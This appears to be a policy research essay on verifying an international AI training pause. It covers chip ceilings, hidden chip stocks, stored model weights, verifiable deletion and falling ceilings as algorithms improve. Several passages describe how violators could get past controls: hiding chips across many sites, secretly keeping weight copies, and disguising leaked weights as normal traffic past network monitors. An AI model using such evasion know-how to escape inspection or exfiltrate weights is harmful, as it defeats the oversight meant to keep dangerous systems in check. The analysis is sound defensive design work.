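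Big companies already train across several sites. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models in more than one data centre, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a run across a dozen huge sites spread over thousands of kilometres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by volunteers over the internet. Training across large sites does little to help a violator with thousands of tiny clusters, but it matters for declared chips. If a violator could connect separate buildings with fast cables, designers couldn't count on the four months it would otherwise need to bring its chips together.

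One remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry the text that a model reads and writes for its users, but not the data that chips must exchange during training. As methods like DiLoCo improve, inspectors would have to make the links even slower. They would also need access to the chips, so the remedy works only for chips they know about.

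### Chips that inspectors never see

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because a state that had 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of them. But many chips would already have been sold when an agreement began, and some of those might never be declared.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how many undeclared AI chips China could keep under the project's Plan A. The estimate assumes that China hides chips competently, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan's controls competently. The group thinks it 80 percent likely that China would end up with a hidden stock of between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of it. Before any allowance for detection, the group's median estimate is about 1.5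 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 1 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

If the same percentages applied to the 42 million H100-equivalents of late 2026, the undeclared stock would be between 42,000 and 588,000. Even the low estimate is above 40,000, the one-year ceiling for an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. A state could give up every chip it had declared and still finish the run in 11 months with 42,000 undeclared ones, or in 25 days with 588,000.

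The simplest way to allow for undeclared chips is to subtract them from the ceiling, which works only if the endpoint is high enough.

| Endpoint (FLOP) | One-year ceiling | Declared chips allowed if 42,000 are hidden | Declared chips allowed if 588,000 are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | None | None |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | 358,000 | None |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 million | 3.96 million | 3.4 million |

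With the high estimate, no ceiling on declared chips can guarantee a year unless the endpoint is above about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Evidence from smuggling suggests how hard it is to count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total and somewhat more than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch used two kinds of evidence. Evidence of chips that went missing from legal trade gave a median of 530,000, and evidence of chips on sale in China gave a reasonably close 700,000.

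Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling investigators detect. Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent and says the evidence isn't enough to determine the true rate.

The sellers of these smuggled chips evaded American officials, but selling them is legal in China, so the chips would not necessarily be hidden from an agreement's inspectors. Many may be running in ordinary data centres that the Chinese government could declare. But if it declared 500,000 of them, outsiders could not tell whether there were more.

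To keep the error below a tenth of a 40,000-chip ceiling, inspectors could miss no more than 4,000 chips. China has about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, so they would have to find at least 999 of every 1,000. The United States has about 30 million, so inspectors there could miss only one in 7,500. The AI Futures Project's estimate is for a Chinese project, but an equally competent American project would start with about seven times as many chips, and Chinese negotiators would surely ask about that difference.

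The limit per site helps a little here. If inspectors can find any site with 10,000 chips, a state that hides 42,000 needs at least five sites. If they can find any site with 1,000, it needs at least 43. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each year of finding any particular site, independent of the others. The chance that every site stays hidden for a year would then be 77 percent with five sites and 11 percent with 43. Smaller sites are harder to find, so the 5 percent would fall as the number of sites rose. But one discovery might start an investigation that exposes the rest.

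### Would a hidden project be too slow to matter?

The AI Futures Project is less worried about hidden chips than one would expect from these numbers. In its scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and still needs more than ten years to build superintelligence. One reader was puzzled that the project would need so long, since the pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive and companies have to publish their research.

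The group answers that research depends heavily on computing power. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. The plan is also designed to make progress come from more chips instead of better algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a chip.

If the speed of research were proportional to the number of chips, a year of work would take the project 200 years. If it rose with the square root of the number of chips, the same work would take about 14 years, which is close to what the scenario describes. With the median of 1.5 million chips, it would take about eight years.

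Suppose half of the world's 42 million chips do research in 2026. By the same rule, a covert project with 42,000 chips would work about 22 times more slowly than everyone else does now, and one with 588,000 about six times more slowly. According to the September 2026 pause proposal, AI that could fully improve itself was one or two years away. At these speeds, the covert projects would need six to 45 years to reach it, well over the proposal's target of two to three.

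Yet 588,000 chips could also do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 25 days. The two results differ because the ceiling formula assumes the violator already knows what to train and only has to do the computing. The AI Futures Project assumes that most of the remaining work is research, where each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. Its answer is convincing if the prohibited system is several discoveries away. But if the method is already known, perhaps because the last discoveries came out before the agreement, a hidden stock of this size is easily enough to train the system.

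A strict ceiling also makes hidden chips more valuable. A state with 100,000 hidden chips is far behind when the rest of the world has 200 million, but it is the world's largest AI power if every other state has cut its stock to 40,000. The other states could not then catch up quickly, so they would depend even more on finding the hidden chips and shutting them down.

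## Stored model weights and the chip ceiling

A state can hide a file of model weights far more easily than a building full of chips, and the weights make any chips it has more useful. A violator can train the stored model further or use it for research on a successor.

Enriched uranium helps only in the first way. The 300 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran could keep had already received about a fifth of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

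### Training that a violator can skip

To allow for the first effect, subtract the compute that the stored weights save before dividing:

chip ceiling = (endpoint compute − compute saved) ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × target warning period)

With an endpoint of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and no stored weights, the one-year ceiling was about 40,000 H100-equivalents. If a permitted model saves a violator 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three-fifths of the work remains and the ceiling falls to 24,000. Designers who overlooked the model and allowed 40,000 chips would get about seven months of warning instead of a year.

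The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor estimate of the saving. The next table shows three models that Epoch AI rates about equally on its capability index, which combines many tests into one score. The last column gives the endpoint minus each model's training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | One-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 0 |
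| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 34,700 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 39,500 |

Applied literally, the limit would allow no chips to a state that kept Grok 4's weights, but nearly the full 40,000 to a state that kept those of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model of about the same ability. Epoch marks the first two compute figures as speculative, but only very large errors could account for an 86-fold gap.

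A better measure is the compute a violator would need to reproduce the model today. If developers can now match Grok 4 with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its weights save a violator roughly that much, regardless of how much compute xAI used, and lower the chip ceiling by only about 1 percent. The saving is larger for a model at the current frontier, because nobody yet knows how to reproduce it with much less compute than its developer used.

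Even then, a violator may not be able to use all of it. Further training improves a model but doesn't add weights to it, so if the prohibited system has to be much larger, the violator may need to train a new model from scratch and use the old one only to write training data.

A second copy of a model's weights gives a state no better starting point than the first, whereas two tonnes of enriched uranium contain twice as much enrichment work as one. A limit on stored weights therefore limits the best model a state may keep.

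### Research done by the stored model

The subtraction leaves out the model's contribution to research during the breakout. Suppose the stored weights save no training, but the model helps the violator's researchers double algorithmic efficiency in three months. The final training run on 40,000 chips then takes six months instead of a year, and the violator has the prohibited system after nine months. To restore a one-year breakout time, designers would have to lower the ceiling to about 27,000 chips. If a stronger model could help the researchers double efficiency in one month, breakout with 40,000 chips would take seven months, and the ceiling would have to be about 22,000 to restore the year.

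With both effects, the ceiling is

(W − w) / (a(T − h)),

where W is the final run in chip-years, w the part of it that the stored weights save, T the target warning period in years, h the time the research takes and a the factor by which it raises algorithmic efficiency. A model that saves 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (w = 16,000) and also helps to double efficiency in three months brings the ceiling down from 40,000 to 16,000. If the doubling took more than six months, the violator would do better to skip the research and start the run at once.

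This still understates the designers' difficulty, because the violator could train an improved model early and use it to find the next improvement. It also assumes that the designers know a and h, which they would have to estimate for a model that may be only weeks old.

Chip limits restrict running a model less than they restrict training one. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The weights of the best open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, so a copy would fit in the memory of a single exempt cluster under MIRI's draft, which allows 1.28 terabytes. A thousand such clusters could run a thousand copies without being connected to each other, though they might struggle to train a large model together.

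### A stronger model or twice the chips

The September 2026 pause proposal set the trade-off between weights and chips at N chips with a stronger model or 2N chips with a weaker one. Its author had in mind OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.0. The factor of two is illustrative and not based on data.

The formula at least shows what would have to be true for the rate to hold. Suppose Fable 5.0 gave a violator no help, so the ceiling stayed at 40,000. GPT-6 would then halve the ceiling if its weights saved the violator 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, or if it helped triple algorithmic efficiency within four months. Many combinations of smaller effects would also halve it.

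Developers could run a small experiment to measure how much training stored weights save, by training one model from stored weights and another from scratch and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same score. To measure how much a model helps with research, they could give two similar teams the same number of chips but different AI models, and compare how far each team reduces the compute needed to train a small, harmless system. They would have to repeat this with different numbers of chips, because a strong model may help a team less if the team has few chips to run it on. A successful trial would also produce better algorithms, which would shorten everybody's breakout time. Asking the teams to reproduce known results would avoid this, provided the models hadn't been trained on those results.

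Current tests mostly cover software engineering, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes tracking how well AI systems do software engineering, run experiments, replicate research and generate ideas, with human results for comparison. Companies have better evidence in their records of how much work their researchers get done and whether people or AI wrote the code, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that these records are proprietary. It also warns that AI could do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress, if the extra automation is needed just to keep the present pace. So even a company that knew AI wrote nearly all its code wouldn't know its value of a.

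An agreement could oblige companies to share such records with inspectors. Until someone has used them to estimate the exchange rate between model weights and chips, it would be unwise to let a state keep twice as many chips because it gave up its best model.

### The case for deleting the strongest models

The proposal's author believes that GPT-6 would drastically speed up the development of AI that can improve itself. To reach the target breakout time of two to three years, the author would therefore delete at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author calls this a "gut instinct" and does not think a pause that kept GPT-6 would be hopeless.

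Deleting model weights is conceivable because so few organisations hold them. Customers send requests to a company's servers and get answers, but never receive the weights. Deletion would also end distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The author says Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation.

The delay from deleting a model's weights depends on how many chips a state has. Suppose the model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to rebuild with known methods. The United States could do that in under three hours if it could use its whole stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents at once. A state with 40,000 chips would need about ten weeks. Deletion is therefore useful only alongside a chip ceiling, and more useful the lower the ceiling is.

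### The floor set by published models

Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so deleting stored weights can set a violator back only to the level of the best open model.

Open-weight models are not very far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap was 93 days. The gap had been 64 days when the model's weights were released on 4 November.

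Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Fable 5.1, a closed model on the September list for deletion. By this measure, deleting Fable 5.1 would no longer have lowered anybody's starting point within about two months.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that open models trail by six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to questions they can see.

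None of these scores measures how much a model speeds up AI research, which a breakout estimate needs. They also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, so the true gap is probably longer.

A small violator could take much longer than three months to repeat three months of the whole industry's progress. Under the square-root rule from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a project with 40,000 chips would do research about 23 times more slowly than the world does now, and would need nearly six years to make up 93 days of progress. That is an upper estimate, because the people who built the deleted models would remember how they did it. If they remembered everything, the delay would shrink to the ten weeks of computing in the earlier example. Within that range, the delay would depend mostly on how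 much of the know-how had spread.

The floor also rises with every release, so an agreement would have to stop the publication of stronger models before any deletion began. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on open releases among the measures a halt would need. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A public negotiation over deletion might speed up publication, since a company that expects to lose a model has less reason to keep it secret.

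American negotiators would also object that if both countries deleted every model more capable than the best open one, the United States would give up its lead and China would give up little. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, while the best open model is Chinese.

### What inspectors can establish about deletion

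Inspectors can confirm that a particular drive no longer holds a particular file, most simply by watching someone shred the drive. Methods called proofs of secure erasure let them check a device without destroying it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, in which the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, leaving no room for the old contents. The inspector then asks for random pieces of the new data and times the replies. A device that had kept its old contents and stored the random data elsewhere would have to fetch the missing pieces, and would answer too late.

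Bursuc and colleagues designed this for small, cheap devices, but the larger problem is that it covers only the device being inspected. A one-terabyte model fits on one ordinary drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under 15 minutes. Barnett adds that training spreads copies across many chips and leaves saved versions behind. A developer that wanted to keep a copy could extract it from its own hardware much more easily than an outside thief could. Even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

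If inspectors find 999 of every 1,000 chips, they have done most of their job, because the state keeps only a thousandth of its computing power. But they have to find every copy of a model, because a state with one copy left still has the model. If there were 1,000 copies and inspectors had a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37 percent chance of finding them all.

Other states can't verify that a state has deleted its model weights, which undermines any deal that trades deletion for a higher chip ceiling. A state that offered to delete its best model in return for twice as many chips would gain the chips but could secretly keep a copy of the model. A cautious designer would set the ceiling as if the strongest model a state had ever trained still existed, and count deletion only as extra margin.

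Deleting the weights would still add some safety margin. A violator who kept a secret copy couldn't use it to serve customers or help with lawful research, would have to run it on chips that inspectors aren't watching, and would risk being reported by any employee who knew about it.

### Storing the weights or guarding them

The two governments could instead encrypt the weights and split the key between them, so that neither could open the file alone. This adapts proposals Finke describes, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding a key. If research later showed that the model was safe, the governments could restore it. A company that expects to get its model back has less reason to hide a copy. But sealing one copy doesn't show whether others exist, so sealed storage is no better than deletion for setting the chip ceiling.

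It might also be possible to keep a model in service while making it hard to steal. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining the weights to secure, closely monitored data centres. MIRI thinks inspectors could then perhaps watch every running copy, if there are few data centres. The security has to work against the operator as well as outsiders, since the operator's own government may be the violator. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the measures that need years of development.

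In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to monitor all data entering and leaving the building. Inspectors would tap every data cable with passive optical splitters and record a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic. They could later demand the original data for any piece of traffic, use the fingerprint to detect any alteration, and have a secure facility check that the data was legitimate. The group expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

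Random checks could catch most attempts to leak weights over the network, because weights are so large compared with ordinary answers. Suppose a data centre sends out 10 terabytes a day and inspectors check 30 random pieces of it daily. An operator who leaked a one-terabyte model would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, whether the leak took a day or a year, because a slower leak faces more checks. This assumes that the checks always recognise leaked weights, which an operator would try to disguise as normal traffic, and that the operator can't compress the file much. The checks also can't catch somebody who carries a drive out of the door, or copies that left before the network taps were installed.

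*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions two changes developers could make to models. They could build models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful. They could also look for ways to make models resist further training. Making models impossible to retrain would remove the first advantage of stored weights but leave the second, because the models could still do research.

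MIRI's draft agreement avoids most of these difficulties by leaving existing models in service and restricting new training and research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this would be technically sufficient if implemented then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. The September proposal argues in effect that they already have. If its author is right about GPT-6, an agreement that keeps current models needs a much lower chip ceiling than one signed a year earlier would have.

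Deleting weights would also harm users, though openly available models limit both the harm and the benefit. If Fable 5.2, the leading public model in December, disappeared, its users could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro and be set back roughly three months. Companies that use AI to defend their networks might lose six or seven months. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as people come to depend on AI, and for that reason would ideally let existing systems keep running.

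The lost chips would affect many more people, because halving a 40,000-chip ceiling would cut off about 23 million of the 46 million users it could serve. If the two-for-one exchange rate were real and inspectors could confirm deletion, most users would probably be better off with the weaker model, because twice as many could use it.

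## How the ceiling falls as algorithms improve

A ceiling of 40,000 chips gives a year of warning only while the prohibited system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute, so this requirement falls over time, and the ceiling has to fall by the same factor. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the one-year ceiling drops from 40,000 H100-equivalents to about 13,000 after one year, 4,400 after two and 1,500 after three.

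If an agreement kept the ceiling at 40,000, breakout time would shrink to four months after one year and to two weeks after three years, even if nobody broke a rule. Scher and Thiergart illustrate how fast algorithms improve with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. They add that developers can use a better training method in their next run. A better algorithm runs on chips a state already has, whereas Iran had to build and install better centrifuges before they shortened its breakout time.

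### Why a violator might wait

Algorithms also improve during the breakout, so a violator can finish sooner by delaying the final run. Suppose the target is three years and the designers divide 40,000 chip-years by three years, which allows 13,300 chips. A violator who starts immediately needs the full three years. One who waits 13 months can use better algorithms, which reduce the run from 40,000 chip-years to about 12,100. That run takes another 11 months, so the breakout takes two years instead of three.

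To find the best time to start, let W be the final run in chip-years with today's algorithms, T the target warning period in years and g the continuous growth rate of efficiency. This rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, so for threefold gains it is ln 3, or 1.10. If the violator leaves L years for the run, it starts after T − L years and needs

We^(−g(T − L)) / L chips.

A longer run needs fewer chips for the same amount of work, but it has to start earlier, with worse algorithms. The two effects balance when the run length L equals 1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. For threefold gains per year, that is about 11 months. If the warning period is shorter than that, the violator needs the fewest chips by starting at once.

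The ceiling has to stay at or below the number of chips that the best-timed run would need. For a breach that begins t years after the designers estimated W, it is therefore

We^(−gt) / T, if T is at most 1/g, and

gWe^(1 − g(t + T)), if T is longer.

The table compares this with simple division for threefold gains and a breach that begins today.

| Target warning period | Ceiling by simple division | Ceiling if the violator can wait |
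|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40,000 | 39,800 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| 3 years | 13,300 | 4,400 |
| 5 years | 8,000 | 490 |

Waiting for better algorithms would barely help a violator under a one-year target, because the best training run takes nearly the whole year. For longer targets, each additional year divides the ceiling by three. A three-year target today gives the same ceiling as a one-year target set two years from now, because in both cases the violator would finish three years from now, using the same algorithms.

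Algorithmic progress changes how designers should allow for an uncertain endpoint. With fixed algorithms, designers who wanted a minimum of one year had to set a ten-year target to cover a possible tenfold error in the endpoint. With threefold annual gains, a ten-year target would allow only two chips, but a three-year target covers most of the error. If the true endpoint were a tenth of the estimate, a state with the 4,400 chips allowed under the three-year target would still need 11 months.

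*The longest training run* (Epoch AI, 2022) used the same reasoning to argue that companies were unlikely to train a model for more than 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later with better hardware and algorithms would overtake it. That limit implies that hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of about 0.8 a year. The limit here is shorter, at 11 months, even though the violator's chips stay the same, because algorithms that improve threefold a year have a continuous growth rate of 1.1 on their own.

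The calculation assumes that a run keeps the algorithms it started with. Engineers can change some things partway through, such as the training data. If they could adopt every improvement immediately without losing earlier work, there would be no reason to wait, and the three-year ceiling would fall to

gW / (e^(gT) − 1),

or about 1,700 chips. The one-year ceiling would fall to 22,000. Real runs probably come somewhere between the two cases.

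The three-year ceiling of 4,400 chips also assumes that the violator keeps getting new algorithms after the breach, from its own researchers, theft or other countries' publications. If it got none, it would gain nothing by waiting, and simple division would give the right ceiling. Under the square-root rule in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a project with 40,000 chips and no outside help would do research about 23 times more slowly than the world does now, so the ceiling could stay close to 13,300. If designers can't be sure of cutting a violator off from new research, 4,400 is the safer limit.

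### How fast algorithms have improved

The threefold rate comes from Ho and co-authors (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold over the period, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, or gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

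One objection is that later models had more compute as well as better algorithms, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the total gain about tenfold. The yearly gain would then be a factor of about 2.2.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much compute each invention saved. Together, the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including other researchers' estimates for inventions the team had not tested, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

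They found the most likely explanation for the rest by varying the size of the runs. Much of the gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. By extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be as little as 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, since none of their transformers had more than 29 million weights.

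If new algorithms save more on larger training runs, a state with few chips benefits less from them. This matters less for a one-year ceiling of 40,000 chips, which is enough for a run as large as any known one. But a violator who waits two years and then trains on 4,400 chips would do a run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the original size. Some of the new algorithms would save less on that run, so the true three-year ceiling would be higher. If the yearly gain were 2.1-fold, the ceiling would be about 8,700 chips.

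Better training data may help small runs more than large ones, so it isn't settled that small runs always gain less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. For runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these make about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

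The rate also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare one series of ever-larger modern models with an LSTM and with an ordinary transformer. Efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year against the LSTM but not at all against the transformer. A violator would start from today's best methods, so a rate that includes the switch to transformers may overstate how fast the endpoint will fall.

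Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets a growth rate of 0.92 (range 0.42 to 2.02), which is a 2.5-fold gain each year (range 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold). The estimate with the most weight measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model, rather than train it, has fallen for a fixed score on science questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measures how much capability has risen for a fixed amount of training compute, and finds gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale.

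### The faster fall in loss since February 2026

None of these rates covers the latest models well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published pretraining losses for 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before, here OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

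A slope seven times steeper doesn't mean that g is seven times higher. As a rough rule, loss falls by the same amount each time compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency rises by a given factor. If algorithms alone explained both slopes, and the old slope reflected threefold yearly gains, the new one would require gains of 3⁷, or more than 2,000-fold, a year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains, which would put the three-year ceiling at 250 chips.

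More likely, OpenAI caught up on several things at once. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then within a few months solved the problem, applied two years of research and enlarged its runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Since late 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old slope. This average is probably a better guide to the underlying trend than either slope, though it still reflects both larger runs and better algorithms. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

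Loss also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models.

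A better measurement would estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match each new model. Davidson expects that AI companies already make this estimate and asks them to publish the data. Inspectors would need the same data to set a ceiling that falls as algorithms improve.

### The ceiling at slow and fast rates

The ends of Tadepalli's range serve as the slow and fast rates in the next table.

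| Yearly gain | Best length of the final run | One-year ceiling today | One-year ceiling after 3 years | Three-year ceiling today | Three-year ceiling after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 29 months, or the whole warning period if shorter | 40,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 3,700 |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 40,000 | 1,500 | 4,400 | 160 |
| 7.5-fold | 6 months | 29,000 | 70 | 510 | 1 |

For a one-year target, the choice of rate hardly affects the ceiling at first, but after three years the slow rate allows more than 160 times as many chips as the fast one. Designers can therefore start with a poor estimate of g, provided they can measure it and lower the ceiling soon after.

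A three-year target depends on g from the first day, because setting the chip limit requires forecasting three years of algorithmic progress. If the designers assumed threefold annual gains and allowed 4,400 chips, but the true gain was 7.5-fold, the warning time would be just under two years.

### What a research ban could do

An agreement can also try to reduce g. MIRI's draft does this because better algorithms and software could keep making AI systems more capable even if large training runs stopped, as Scher and colleagues explain. The draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

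Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much a ban could achieve. In its baseline, efficiency rises about 2.1-fold each time the total research ever done doubles. Research effort, measured by the staff of AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that growth rate, all past research adds up to about 14 months of work at today's pace. If effort stayed at today's level, the total would double in 14 months, and the next doubling would take 28. If a ban cut research to a tenth of today's level, the first doubling would take almost 12 years.

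The next table uses these figures to estimate the effect on the ceiling. It assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

| Research during the agreement | Efficiency gain after 3 years | One-year ceiling after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | 16-fold | 2,500 |
| Stays at today's level | 3.9-fold | 10,000 |
| Falls to a tenth | 1.3-fold | 31,000 |
| Falls to a hundredth | 1.03-fold | 39,000 |

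Even freezing the number of researchers would leave the ceiling four times as high as it would be if that number kept growing. A moderately effective ban would nearly stop the ceiling from falling.

These estimates are probably too favourable to a ban. If today's researchers often duplicate one another's work, losing nine-tenths of them would slow progress by less than nine-tenths. For example, if it takes four times the research effort to double the rate of progress, efficiency would still double in three years under a ban that left a tenth of the effort. The model also measures research effort by counting people, while AI does a growing share of the work. Davidson says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research. A small illegal team with strong models could therefore do more research than we would expect from its size.

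A violator would also stop obeying the research ban once it broke the agreement, so the formula needs one rate for the years before the breach and another for the breakout. If efficiency rose 1.3-fold over three years under the ban, and the violator then tripled it each year, the three-year ceiling at that point would be about 3,500 chips, compared with 160 without the ban.

Whatever the ban does to future research, published methods remain available to everyone. Thousands of people have copies of the papers and code, and the people who developed unpublished methods remember them. Developers may also know of improvements they haven't yet used in a large run, as gw believes was the case at OpenAI. If a year's worth of these improvements, a threefold gain, were still unused when an agreement began, the one-year ceiling should start at 13,000 instead of 40,000.

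The September 2026 pause proposal predicts that a ban would stop most efficiency research, but that some people would continue illegally and eventually release their results. A released method that improved efficiency by 20 percent would lower every state's ceiling by a sixth, from 40,000 to 33,000.

Enforcement would be hardest for research that needs very few chips. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, half as many as MIRI's draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records. But their model has 124 million weights, and some of the tricks that speed up its training may not help a model a thousand times larger.

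### Whether progress would slow without large experiments

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because some improvements help only in large runs. These improvements bring little benefit to people who can't do large runs, and they are harder to find because they may look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests. Under MIRI's draft, the largest lawful run would be 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 the size of the run that trained Grok 4. Improvements that show up only above that size would stay hidden until a violator tested them, and each test would use time and chips the violator needed for its final run.

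Davidson agrees that measured rates overstate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, but thinks the error is small. In an invented example, a company triples its compute in a year, and the previous year's methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute to match its new model. Tested at the old scale, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. AI companies probably compare methods from one year, or even a few months, to the next, so compute has little time to grow and distort the result. Using 2.5-fold instead of threefold gains would raise the three-year ceiling from 4,400 to 6,400 chips.

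However, Davidson assumes that compute stays constant. A ceiling of 40,000 chips would remove more than 99 percent of the computing power that American researchers can use today, so the slowdown could be much larger than in that example. Evidence from AI-assisted research suggests the slowdown could be smaller. Davidson says a shortage of compute for experiments did not hold back the recent doubling in speed, though a shortage could still appear later. Improvements in data may also need fewer large experiments. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could find many of these improvements by testing different datasets.

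Designers would be unwise to raise the ceiling in the hope that algorithmic progress will slow. If it doesn't, the warning period will be too short, and they may not find out before a violation. Leaving a slowdown out of the calculation is safer. States will have given up chips unnecessarily if one occurs, but the ceiling can rise again once measurements show it.

### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

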